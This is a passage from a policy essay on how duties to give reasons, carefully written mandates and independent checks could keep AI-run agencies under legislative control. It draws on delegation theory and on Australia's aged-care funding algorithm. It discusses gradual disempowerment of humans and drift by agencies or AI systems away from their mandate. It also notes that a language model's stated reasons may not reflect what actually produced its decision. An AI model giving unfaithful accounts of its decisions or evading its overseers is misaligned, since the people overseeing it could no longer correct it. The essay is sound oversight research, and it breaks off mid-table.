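# How required reasons could keep AI-run institutions under human direction

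## AI-run institutions and what steering one requires

An AI-run institution is a public or private body in which AI systems make most decisions, or settle them in practice even if a person formally approves them. It could be a welfare agency, a bank or a tax office. Like any institution, it answers to people who need some way to see where its decisions are heading and to change them. One old way to provide this is a duty to give reasons, which requires an institution to state its grounds for a decision, a regulation or the design of a system. Lawmakers and judges developed such duties for human officials, and it is an open question how far they could serve the same purpose when AI systems make most of the decisions.

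Part of Australia's aged-care system already works this way. An assessor interviews an older person who needs help at home and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then sets the funding level. An official told a Senate hearing in 2026 that the delegate, who formally makes the decision, cannot legally override that level, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the entries describe the person accurately. The algorithm does not receive notes typed into the free-text boxes, which are used to help write a support plan. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law also show that delegates issue the decisions under the Act, but assessors are told not to use the override function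 to alter anyone's ongoing home-support level.

*Aged care single assessment system*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it does not learn from data. Whether an institution is AI-run depends on who or what decides the outcome, and a fixed scoring rule can displace an official's judgement as thoroughly as a neural network can, even if an outsider would find the published rule easier to read.

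Being AI-run is also a matter of degree. In 2002 two Dutch scholars of public administration, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described a shift from "street-level" bureaucracies, where officials judge cases face to face, to "screen-level" ones, where they work within templates on a computer, and then to "system-level" ones, where software handles routine cases and the remaining staff design and maintain it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) treats current AI as a possible continuation of that shift. We can roughly measure how far an institution has moved by the share of its decisions in which a human's contrary judgement would have changed the result. For decisions on Australian home-support levels, the share is close to zero. Where staff may override the software but seldom do, the share is hard to estimate, because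 the records don't show whether staff agreed with the software or simply approved its output without checking.

The measure has to cover rules as well as cases. In Australia, people still wrote the scoring rules, and ministers still set the budget. An institution is more fully AI-run when AI systems also draft the rules, choose what to measure and review one another's work.

### Legibility, turned around

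Outsiders facing such an institution lack what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments made their own populations readable. In a phrase quoted in Rinehart's *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (2024), the book calls the premodern state "partially blind", since it had little idea who its subjects were, what they owned or what their land yielded. Scott's Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), illustrates the remedy with a road between two Connecticut towns. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which works well for locals. But several nearby towns also have a "Durham Road", so an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77". Permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and cadastral surveys (registers of who holds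 which land) did the same job on a national scale, letting an official who had never visited a place identify a particular person or field there.

Legibility in Scott's history is, as Rinehart puts it, the view from the systematiser to the person. With an AI-run institution the direction reverses, and legibility means how far outsiders such as citizens, legislators and ministers can understand what the institution is doing, and why, well enough to act on it.

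The reversed problem is older than AI. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Schmitz and Bryson interpret bureaucratic hierarchy, delegation and impersonal procedure partly as ways to keep an organisation understandable to those who direct it. They think AI could add to this, since software can keep complete, searchable records of what it did. But they note that digital systems won't necessarily be built to keep such records, or to keep them unaltered.

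Scott's warnings still apply when the direction is reversed. An outsider in an illegible community has to rely on what Scott's essay calls a "local tracker", a guide who knows the place and can therefore mislead the visitor. A parliament that learns about an agency only from the agency's own explanations is in a similar position. Measuring a thing can also change it. For more than a century France taxed houses by counting their doors and windows, a sensible proxy for size. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. An institution required to give reasons in a certain form may likewise get better at producing that form without improving in any other way.

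If a legislature requires every decision of an AI system to fit a reason a lay reader can follow, it may lose some accurate decisions that rest on patterns nobody can put into a sentence. A strict rule would either forbid those decisions or encourage the institution to invent simpler reasons for them. How much accuracy to give up for readability presumably depends on the stakes. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony imposed a similar simplification on forests. They reduced the forest on paper to a yearly yield of timber, then replanted real forests to match, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields stayed high for nearly a century before the soil gave out, which is a reason to distrust early results from a rule requiring readable reasons.

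### Who answers to whom

Holding an institution to account takes more than being able to read it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be one official or a whole agency. The forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the principal that delegated the task, since a court delegates nothing to the agencies it reviews. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to report the facts of its conduct to the forum, and to explain and justify that conduct. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a minister's resignation or the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television. Bovens requires only that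 consequences be possible, and avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose one and still obtain redress.

Publishing information falls short of this. Bovens counts open government as only a precondition of accountability, since it does not oblige any particular forum to look. Requiring reasons also falls short, because a reason supplies only one part of the scheme, the account. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the first step of accountability as a "reason-giving requirement", followed by debate and consequences. The other parts of the scheme are needed too, and AI complicates at least the first and the last of them.

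Long before AI, outsiders struggled to identify the actor responsible for a policy because they couldn't easily tell which official had contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and writes that conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Software adds more contributors, including the supplier, the engineers, the people who assembled the data, and the manager who chose a threshold and has since changed jobs. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility is lost in this way "ethics sinks", and they argue that these result from design decisions and are not a necessary effect of AI. If they are right, an institution can always name someone who answers for a system, though it may choose not to.

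Officials respond to penalties because they mind losing money, rank or liberty, and Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucratic discipline depends on this responsiveness. Fining software accomplishes nothing, so an account that software produces helps a forum only if a person or organisation with something to lose is answerable for it.

In a parliamentary democracy these relationships form a chain. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants and semi-independent agencies. Each is accountable to whoever delegated to them. Bovens notes that everyone in the chain is both a principal and an agent, except the voters, who are only principals, and the civil servants who carry out policy, who are only agents. In an AI-run institution those civil servants delegate to AI, which adds another link.

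Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation, starts from the fact that agents know things their principals do not. The hidden information differs at each link in the chain of delegation. Voters see speeches and recorded votes but little of the bargaining behind them, and they vote only every few years, on everything at once. Legislators see the statute they passed and the reports they ask for, but mostly not how officials filled in the statute. Yet according to Schmitz and Bryson, civil servants routinely specify vague legislation and reconcile conflicting instructions. Even direct questions may reveal little. When the Australian senators asked who had removed the human override, they learned that the decision was "made by government".

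At the new link, officials see an AI system's inputs and outputs, but with a complex model they may not know which inputs affected the result, what the developers trained it to achieve, or what changed in the supplier's last update. If one AI agent (software that acts on its own) passes part of the task to another, this adds links to the chain that perhaps no official has examined. An official who does not know why the system turned someone down cannot explain the decision to the minister, who then cannot explain it to parliament.

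A civil servant asked to explain a decision usually remembers what she was thinking, even if her memory is rough and self-serving. A language model will also give a reason when asked, but that reason may not describe what produced the decision. Anyone who relies on the reason has to check whether it is faithful in this sense.

### What human staff were doing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have stayed in line in large part because they cannot run without people, and formal reporting up the chain may never have been the main constraint. People rarely notice this dependence on human beings because it has always been there.

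The premise is that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Two kinds of control keep them roughly in line with those interests. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, passing a law or boycotting a company. Implicit control comes from institutions' dependence on people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them educated and reasonably content, whatever its constitution says. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, institutions depend on people less, and implicit control weakens. Explicit control then weakens too, partly because wealth and influence shift away from ordinary people and partly because voting works only if institutions respond to it. Weaker control over one system also weakens control over the others, for instance when companies that no longer need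 many workers use their money to shape the law.

The nearest thing to evidence for the dependence claim is the record of "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less answerable to citizens whose taxes they don't need. The parallel is suggestive but loose. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one as an oil producer, so dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a state answerable to its citizens.

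Kulveit and colleagues observe that officials use discretion in applying laws, that other people can question those officials and hold them to account, and that soldiers and police can refuse an order. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, add whistle-blowing and the habit of questioning instructions. In Zacka's view, these depend on a civil service whose members hold different moral outlooks, so that one may balk at an instruction another would follow. Replacing many officials with one model may well remove that variety, which more capable information processing does not supply.

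Governments will have reasons to replace human staff with AI anyway. AI systems are fast, cheap to copy and consistent, and a state that declines to use them may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build rival power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. For some employers, then, the independence that made human staff a safeguard is a reason to replace them.

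The milder version of their scenario looks quite pleasant from outside. Services improve and petty corruption falls. Elections continue and ministers still sign documents, but they depend on AI systems to advise them on what to legislate, draft the laws, and even interpret existing ones. Oversight boards still meet, but they too need AI to review what the AI did. This can happen without any system seeking power or disobeying anyone, because each can follow its local instructions while the institutions as a whole move in a direction nobody chose.

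"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes requiring that AI systems or their outputs "meet high levels of human understandability", so that people can still navigate law, institutional processes and science on their own. Its other proposals include faster democratic procedures, AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and better forecasting tools. The paper does not specify how high the level of understandability should be, who would judge it, or what should happen to an output that fails. It acknowledges that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and it warns that rules which sacrifice value create an incentive to get around them. That warning also applies to a duty to give intelligible reasons, because meeting the duty would sacrifice some value.

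Such a duty is nonetheless one way to make the proposal more concrete. The claim to test is only that required reasons can replace part of the information that human staff used to provide. Officials provide information when they answer a committee's question or leak a memo. Refusing an order also provides information, but it delays the order too. A written reason cannot delay an order, so if refusal mattered most, better reasons will be a poor substitute.

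Staff and required reasons have different strengths as sources of information. Staff spoke up occasionally, whereas an institution could attach a reason to every decision and let outsiders search them all. Officials forget things and cover for each other, and Weber's ideal civil servant carries out an order exactly as if he agreed with it. Their discretion also made decisions inconsistent. The Australian department defended its tool by arguing that, under the old system, people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Required reasons should be compared with bureaucracies as they actually worked, not with an imagined one whose officials readily explained their objections.

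Staff, though, had the clear advantage that they could leak information. A leak is informative largely because the leaker does not share the institution's interest in how the story comes out, whereas a required reason comes from the institution under scrutiny. A legislature that accepts reasons in place of staff replaces many sources of information with one, the institution itself, which has a stake in how it is judged. I think this is the main difficulty for the whole proposal, and it is why the proposal depends so heavily on whether someone independent can check the reasons.

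### Noticing and redirecting

Better information would be only half of what steering requires. A legislature or other principal gives an institution a mandate, which sets out its purposes, its limits and the trade-offs it should make. The institution drifts when its decisions move lastingly away from that mandate, whether or not anyone intended it. To steer the institution, the principal has to notice the drift and then redirect the institution, which means changing its goals, rules or systems so that its later decisions change in the way the principal wanted.

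People can notice a problem without having the power to fix it, or act without knowing much about what is wrong. An Australian assessor who thinks a funding level is wrong has no power to change it. A legislature can cut an agency's budget or replace its head on a vague sense that something is wrong, and the agency's decisions may stay the same or get worse.

In a human bureaucracy, accountability linked the two fairly well. Bovens points out that accountability looks backward but also shapes later conduct: a minister who is criticized in parliament adjusts the policy, and many actors adjust beforehand because they expect criticism. Much of this effect passes down through people who want to avoid trouble. The link is weaker when software is at the end of the chain, because dismissing the head of the agency does not change any threshold or model weight. Someone has to change the system itself,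 and they can do so only if the institution has kept the necessary authority, technical access and skill rather than signing them away to a supplier.

Human staff also made many small corrections that nobody ordered. A caseworker who saw that a rule was producing nonsense might bend it, or ring a colleague in the policy unit. Some of these corrections were favouritism, but others kept badly drafted rules tolerable. In an AI-run institution, such corrections happen only if somebody has designed the system to allow them, or if somebody outside notices the problem and changes the rule. Noticing problems and redirecting the institution therefore require more deliberate effort, just as the staff who used to do both informally are leaving.

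For reasons to help meet that demand, several things have to go right, roughly in order. The principal has to state the mandate precisely enough that a departure from it would show up in the reasons. Someone has to decide whether to require reasons for actions or accounts of results, and whether explanations should cover single decisions, the model or the whole system. Someone other than the institution has to check that the stated reasons produced the decisions. The reasons then have to reach people who are able and inclined to notice problems in them, and those people need a route to someone with the power to change the institution's course. Because any of this can decay unnoticed, someone also has to test it from time to time, preferably before a crisis.

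## Stating a mandate so that drift shows in the reasons

Suppose a benefits agency refuses more claims this year than last. The legislature may have told it to be stricter, fewer of the applicants may qualify, or the agency may have drifted from its mandate. Nobody can tell which from the refusal figures alone. Someone has to compare them with the mandate, and that works only if the mandate is written in terms that also appear in the agency's records. A mandate to "support those in need" is too vague for this, because an agency could defend almost any refusal rate under it.

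Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a single AI agent can be intelligent and correct at each step and still drift outside what its principal authorised. Similarly, a claims system could make a defensible decision in every case but, over a year, produce a pattern of decisions that no legislator voted for.

### Where drift comes from

Legislators cannot foresee every case, and writing rules even for the cases they can foresee would take too long. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. Whoever carries out the law fills the gaps, perhaps in ways the legislators would have rejected. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, add that legislators leave some gaps on purpose. They imagine a clean-air bill that needs the votes of two factions. One insists on unqualified protection of the air, the other on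 wording that permits some pollution in pristine areas. If the factions cannot compromise, they may write both provisions into the law, knowing that the two could conflict, and leave the outcome to later officials and courts. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50.

A law like that contains two mandates. Human officials can handle the contradiction by favoring one mandate in one case and the other in the next. Software that scores cases needs a definite weight for each, so somebody has to choose the weights, and that may well be an engineer at the supplier.

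Drift also depends on what the principal cannot see. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) explains that most modern work on delegation assumes both that agencies have information politicians lack and that they often have different goals, or different views on how to reach them. If either premise failed, the legislature would have little to worry about. Gersen also reports that researchers do not know what a typical agency tries to maximise. Budgets, power and leisure are all candidates, and some agencies do less than the law allows. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, insisted in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2007 that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies both premises to AI systems, which may be more expert than the people who delegate to them and may not share their aims.

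An institution usually guides its decisions by something it can count, and that proxy may diverge from the goal. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an imaginary city that hands traffic, energy, policing and budgeting to a single AI platform. The platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents there, which draws in still more officers. The records now partly measure where the police are, even though nothing has malfunctioned and no single decision looks wrong. Santoro says he drew the city from patterns in real municipal systems.

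Drift can happen even if nobody does anything. An income limit of $20,000, written into a statute and never updated, shuts out more people each year as wages rise with prices. The political scientists Callander and Krehbiel, in an abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*, point out that fixed laws often have changing effects and that ignoring this can badly erode representative government. In their model, a legislature that needs more than a simple majority to act can offset such drift by delegating to a fairly autonomous agency. So it is useful to give the agency some freedom, because a mandate that fixed every number permanently would cause this kind of drift while preventing another.

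Finally, the people in power change. A newly elected legislature may repeal the old law, which changes the mandate openly and is not drift. The trouble comes when a president or committee chair gets from the agency, through appointments or pressure, something that they could not get through a vote. McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, call this political drift, and distinguish it from agency drift, in which the agency itself departs from the deal behind the statute. (McNollgast is a joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who work on the politics of delegation.)

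### Why exposing drift may not end it

A legislature that discovers drift may be unable to stop it, for reasons that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast model most fully in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989).

Suppose policy is a point on a line from 0 to 100, where a higher number means stricter checks on claimants. The House's ideal is 40 and the Senate's is 60. Each chamber prefers policies closer to its ideal, and a new law needs the consent of both. They compromise on a statute at 50. The agency's leaders would like 70.

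Once the law is in force, the agency adopts a policy of 60. The House wants to return to 50, but the Senate votes against any change because 60 is its ideal. If the agency tried for 70, the two chambers could agree on a new law, since both prefer 60 to 70. The Senate would accept anything down to 50, which is as far from its ideal as 70 is. So 60 is the highest policy the agency can adopt without both chambers being willing to change it.

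The agency can therefore drift only as far as disagreement among those who would have to reverse it allows. If the chambers wanted 48 and 52, the agency could get no further than 52. It could reach 65 if a president with a veto wanted 65 and the chambers lacked the votes to override.

Secrecy helps an agency surprise the legislature with such a move, but the Senate would still block a reversal even if the agency announced the change and gave its true reason. Required reasons alone might therefore leave legislators informed about the change but deadlocked over reversing it.

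Even if no one at the agency wants 70, a supplier's update that makes an AI system stricter has the same effect if it leaves policy between 50 and 60. An update that moves policy to 70 is easier to deal with, because both chambers would gain from correcting it. On this model, the drift hardest to reverse is moderate drift that suits one of the principals.

The Senate gains from the move to 60, but it could still vote to prevent such moves when the law is written, because the chambers may not know then which way the agency will lean. If the agency's future leaders are as likely to want 30 as 70, policy will end up at either 40 or 60. The Senate then has an even chance of getting its ideal or being 20 points from it. The average distance is 10, the same as from the compromise at 50. If the Senate minds large losses more than it values gains of the same size, it will prefer the certainty of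 50. McNollgast mention two other possible motives. Each side may expect drift to be more often unfavourable than favourable, and some constituents, such as firms planning long investments, need the law to remain stable.

### Procedures fixed in advance

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control*, distinguish two means of controlling an agency. One is oversight, which covers monitoring, rewards and punishments, and the other is procedures the agency must follow when it makes decisions. Because oversight can end in deadlock, their remedy relies heavily on procedures that legislators set before anyone knows who will gain from breaking them. In 1977, for example, Congress changed how the EPA makes rules under the Clean Air Act. By their account, the EPA now had to compile a more elaborate written record and state more clearly what it intended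 and on what basis. Congress adopted this duty to give reasons as a means of control, after long debate.

Courts can enforce such a duty by annulling a decision that lacks the required record. This needs no vote in either chamber, so the Senate's satisfaction with 60 no longer protects the agency. The duty also discourages drift. According to McNollgast, an agency must show that its rule matches the statute and rests on reasonable evidence, and it will give up even a departure it could in principle defend when doing so would be too burdensome.

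To continue with invented numbers, suppose the agency's leaders gain 1 for each point they move towards 70, and producing a record good enough to defend a departure of d points from the statute reduces that gain by d²/10. Their net gain is d − d²/10, which is largest when d is 5, so they stop at 55. If they went to 60, their net gain would be zero.

AI could weaken this constraint. If an AI system can assemble the same record for a quarter of the price, the cost falls to d²/40, and the agency's best departure would be 20 points, to 70. Only the threat of new legislation would then restrain it, and it would settle at 60 again. A procedure for an AI-run institution therefore cannot rely on justifications being expensive to write. It has to rule out some departures however well the institution argues for them, and a court can do that only if the mandate sets definite limits.

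Evidence that procedures keep agencies loyal to the deal behind a law is mixed. McCubbins and colleagues expected legislators to "stack the deck" by choosing procedures that favour the groups a law is supposed to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tests this on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays to physicians. The agency had to publish its proposals and invite comments. It responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to those the reform was designed to benefit. This was a single reform, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but the result suggests that a right to comment can help the losers from a law at least as much as its intended winners.

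Procedures also outlast the people who wrote them, sometimes by design. In 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have imposed strict procedures on the agencies of the New Deal, his programme of economic regulation. Six years later, his fellow Democrats helped pass the Administrative Procedure Act, which still governs how US agencies make rules. McNollgast attribute the reversal largely to the Democrats' fear of losing the presidency. They wanted to "hard wire" their policies against a hostile successor, and by then they trusted the courts, where Democratic presidents had been appointing judges for 13 years.

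Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied to the 1989 article in the same journal that year. They argued that it concentrated on agencies that depart from the deal and paid too little attention to later coalitions of legislators. Legislative controls keep an agency close to whichever legislature is in office. In the numerical example, suppose that the agency does whatever the chair of its oversight committee asks. Policy stays at 50 while the chair supports the original deal. A new chair who prefers 40 can move policy to 40, and the House, whose favourite policy is also 40, will block any law to restore 50. If the legislators loosen the chair's hold to prevent this, they give the agency's own leaders more room to move policy to 60.

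AI probably makes this trade-off sharper, because software applies a new chair's setting to every case at once, with no officials to object. A partial answer is to bar anyone, including the agency's head and committee chairs, from changing a setting such as a threshold without publishing a reason that refers to the statute.

Early deadlines may also help. In *A Race for the Regs*, MacDonald and McGrath expect a party that controls both Congress and the presidency to write laws that make agencies issue their rules quickly, because the party can trust the agency now but won't be in power forever. The legislators who struck the bargain are then presumably still there to object if the rules misstate it. For an AI system, an early deadline could apply to the first full statement of its objective and thresholds.

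### How reasons reveal drift, and when they fail to

Once the mandate is in place, changes in the reasons can reveal drift that doesn't show in the totals. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims in the three months before it updates its model and another 10,000 in the three months after. It refuses 4,000 each time, so the refusal rate stays at 40 per cent. But refusals that cite a missing document rise from 400 to 1,600, or from a tenth of refusals to two-fifths, while refusals on other grounds fall from 3,600 to 2,400. Chance doesn't explain a rise that large, because if the underlying share had stayed at a tenth, the number would nearly always have been within about 40 of 400.

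The new model may be failing to recognise photographed documents. It may now check for documents first and stop if one is missing, so that claims the old model would have refused on income are recorded as incomplete. Or the agency may have changed its application form in the same week and confused applicants. Running the old model on the new claims would help separate these explanations. If it also finds about 1,600 claims with a missing document, the update is probably not the cause.

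Whether this counts as drift depends on the mandate. If the law treats documents only as a way to confirm that people qualify, and requires the agency to ask for whatever is missing, then 1,200 more refusals over paperwork depart from the mandate. If the legislature has just ordered stricter proof to deter fraud, the agency is doing as it was told. If the law doesn't address documents, the agency and its critics can argue about the figure indefinitely.

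The table compares this case with two others that the same update might have produced.

| | Before the update | Grounds shift | Refusals rise | Refusals move to rural areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals per 10,000 claims | 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 4,000 |
| Citing a missing document | 400 | 1,600 | 550 | 400 |
| Citing any other ground | 3,600 | 2,400 | 4,950 | 3,600 |
| Refusals of rural claimants | 800 | 800 | 1,100 | 1,300 |

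When refusals rise to 5,500, the mix of stated grounds stays the same, with a tenth still citing a missing document. This could happen if the update made the system demand stronger proof on every ground. Each refusal letter would read like those from before the update, so someone who studied only the letters would miss the change, which is visible in the number of refusals.

In the last column, the refusal total and the stated grounds stay the same, but the system has begun to refuse 500 more rural claimants and 500 fewer urban ones, perhaps because it now relies on a database with poor records of rural addresses. An agency that records only totals and grounds would not see this change. It would also have to count refusals by area, and it is unlikely to start doing so in time unless the mandate already names the groups to count.

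That count would still miss some drift. The stated grounds could stay the same while something unstated comes to determine the decisions, and the only way to detect this is to test whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The 10,000 claims also leave out people who never apply because they hear that the agency has become difficult.

All these comparisons work only if the agency sorts its reasons into the same categories before and after the update. If "missing document" becomes part of a new category called "unable to verify", the jump from 400 to 1,600 is hidden, even if no one meant to hide it. A mandate can guard against this by fixing the list of grounds, or by requiring the agency to use the old and new lists side by side for some months after any change.

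### Why a reason binds the institution that gives it

Reasons can be counted, but they are also useful individually, because a reason commits whoever gives it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this argument in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and returned to it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), where he explains that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Someone who says she gives to a charity because it feeds starving children should not be surprised when a friend asks her to support another charity that does the same. If she declines, she will be expected to explain why, perhaps by pointing to a difference between the two charities or saying that she has run out of money.

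Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people reasonably rely on the reason, so the giver is committed to deciding later cases the same way unless something outweighs that commitment. This includes cases whose details the giver cannot yet know.

A benefits agency that refuses a claim because it lacks a tenancy certificate has in effect announced a rule about claims without one. If 1,900 claims lack a certificate, and the agency refuses 1,600 of them for that reason but grants the other 300, it needs to explain what sets the 300 apart. An outsider can ask for that explanation without access to the model. There may be a good reason, such as a landlord's letter that served the same purpose. If there isn't, the certificate probably didn't decide the cases, or the agency is treating similar cases differently.

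A human example is *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. The Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state once a state court enforces it. Taken literally, that reason would also apply to wills, contracts and trespass claims with a racial motive, but the Court declined to extend it that far in later cases. To Schauer, a court's refusal to follow its own reason suggests that it never took the reason very seriously.

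A benefits agency has more reason to stand by its earlier decisions than an individual usually does, because people rely on what it tells them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that individuals do not normally feel bound to decide as they did before and are free to reconsider if they think they were wrong. But it makes an exception where someone has relied on the earlier decision, as an applicant does who gets a certificate after reading that the agency refuses claims without one. The agency's commitment is only presumptive, so it can still change course if it gives a reason for doing so. A legislature watching for drift would want to see that reason.

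Because a stated reason commits an institution in later cases, institutions have cause to keep their reasons vague or narrow. Schauer defends some reticence in courts, since a judge who gives a broad reason constrains the court in cases nobody has imagined yet. An agency may prefer "insufficient evidence" for the same reason, since the phrase fits almost any refusal and commits the agency to almost nothing. A reason that lists every detail of one claimant's file is too narrow, because it covers only that claimant. The mandate therefore has to define how specific a reason must be. A sensible test is whether a stranger could use the reason to predict the decision in the next similar case.

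A person or an institution must also be responsible for keeping the commitment. When a language model writes refusal letters for an agency, the reasons in them bind the agency rather than the model, which may never see the letters it wrote before. The agency therefore has to arrange for somebody to compare later decisions with earlier reasons. The reasons can bind the agency even if they don't reflect how the decision was actually made. Schauer thinks that many judicial opinions justify a result that the judge reached on other grounds, yet lawyers still hold courts to the reasons given in them. An AI system's after-the-fact justification could bind an agency in the same way.

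### What a mandate for an AI system has to fix

Under a 1928 U.S. Supreme Court decision, Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Caputo suggests a similar test for delegation to AI systems. The principle can be quite general when human officials will interpret it, but for software, someone eventually has to turn it into numbers. If the mandate gives no guidance on those numbers, nobody can say later that they have drifted.

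A mandate needs to state its objective first, giving both the goal in ordinary words and the measure that the system will use in its place. A benefits law, for example, might set the goal of paying everyone who qualifies and use as its measure the share of decisions that an independent review upholds. Writing the two side by side lets people check periodically whether they have diverged, as crime and recorded incidents did in Santoro's city.

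The agency will sometimes refuse people who qualify and sometimes pay people who don't, and it can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. The legislature can also state this trade-off, as a ratio. Suppose it regards a wrongful refusal as k times as bad as a wrongful payment, and the system estimates a probability p that a claimant qualifies. The expected harm is k × p from refusing and 1 − p from paying. The agency should pay whenever k × p is larger, which means when p is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 0.2 if k is 4 and 0.5 if k is 1.

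The formula can also be used to work out how a given threshold weighs the two errors. An engineer who raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5, perhaps to meet a savings target, has decided that a wrongful refusal is no worse than a wrongful payment. This overrides a judgement that belonged to the legislature, even though it looks like a technical adjustment. Santoro similarly distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, in which nobody with authority has settled a trade-off.

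A mandate that fixes only the threshold is not enough, because the threshold's meaning depends on the model. Suppose that one in five claimants scored at 0.2 qualifies before an update, and two in five do afterwards. The threshold is still 0.2, but the agency now turns away people with a 40 per cent chance of qualifying, as though a wrongful refusal were only one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment. It is safer to put the ratio of the two harms in the mandate and have the agency recalculate the threshold for each new model and publish the calculation. Caputo thinks an AI system could reasonably do much of this technical work if it has clear guidance and, perhaps, if an accountable person accepts or rejects the result.

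The mandate should also list the groups to track, such as rural claimants, and specify how large a difference between groups requires an explanation. Small groups need some care, since the refusal rate among 50 people can vary widely by chance. Santoro goes further and would let legislators build limits on unequal treatment into the objective itself.

Lastly, the mandate has to list the events that require the agency to justify the system again. Some are easy to spot, such as a new model, supplier or data source, or an amendment to the law. Others are changes in the records, so a rule might require a new justification whenever the share of refusals citing any one ground moves by more than five percentage points. In the example, that rule would have applied once refusals for missing documents passed 600 out of 4,000, long before they reached 1,600. Santoro adds falling performance and reports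 of harm as triggers, and would have some systems pause automatically when their results leave the expected range. Fixed triggers are valuable partly because the agency cannot decide for itself whether a change is important enough to mention.

Legislators who could not agree on a clean-air policy may not agree on a value for k either, which leaves the agency to choose one. If it must publish its choice, everyone at least has a baseline for measuring later movement, although the baseline is the agency's reading of the law and the chambers may be unable to overturn it. The chambers can improve their position by deciding in advance what happens after a trigger. If the old version of the system stays in use until both chambers approve the new one, an agency that wants to move policy from 50 to 60 has to persuade the House, and a deadlock leaves policy at 50. This rule suits only large changes,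 such as a new value for k, because it would be far too slow for routine updates and would freeze rules that changing circumstances have made outdated.

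## Requiring reasons for actions or accounts of results

A legislature that has stated a mandate can ask an institution for its reasons, which explain a decision at the time, or for an account of results, which shows how the decision turned out. Economists who study delegation have found that asking for both is safest in some settings, since the legislature can ignore whatever it doesn't need. They have also found settings where agents make worse decisions because whoever delegated to them can see what they decide.

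### When more information cannot hurt

The classic argument for observing more than results comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979). In one of its examples, an owner pays a repairman to maintain a machine. Both careful work and good luck make the machine last longer, and the owner cannot watch the work. The owner therefore ties pay to how long the machine runs, so the repairman earns less when luck is bad. If the owner can find out which component failed, and some components were outside the repairman's control, the owner can pay more for the same running time when one of those components failed. The repairman then faces less risk but has as much reason to work, and both can be better off.

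Holmstrom proves that a free extra signal can make both the principal and the agent better off exactly when it carries information about the agent's effort that the outcome alone does not. Even a very noisy signal can help, because the contract can give it a small weight. The principal can also save money by investigating only after bad outcomes, or at random.

This result assumes that the agent's hidden choice is how hard to work, and that the principal commits in advance to a rule linking pay to what it observes. Officials hoping for promotion and suppliers hoping for a renewed contract often face no such rule. Their superiors or customers form an impression afterwards from whatever they happen to see.

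### When seeing the action makes decisions worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) models an expert in that position. The *state* is the fact that determines which decision is right, such as whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. The expert has a *private signal*, which is evidence about the state that the principal does not see. An able expert's signal is more accurate. The expert then takes an *action*, and the *consequence* is good if the action matches the state. Pay is fixed, and the expert cares only about how likely the principal thinks the expert is to be able, because the principal will keep an able expert and may replace any other. Experts do not know their own ability.

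Prat's abstract numerical example could describe fraud investigators. In this version, half of all claims are fraudulent and half of all investigators are able. An able investigator's evidence always points to fraud when a claim is fraudulent, but is no better than a coin toss when the claim is honest. An ordinary investigator's evidence is no better than a coin toss on any claim. Out of 800 claims, the evidence would point as follows.

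| Investigator and claim | Evidence points to fraud | Evidence points to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Able, fraudulent claim | 200 | 0 |
| Able, honest claim | 100 | 100 |
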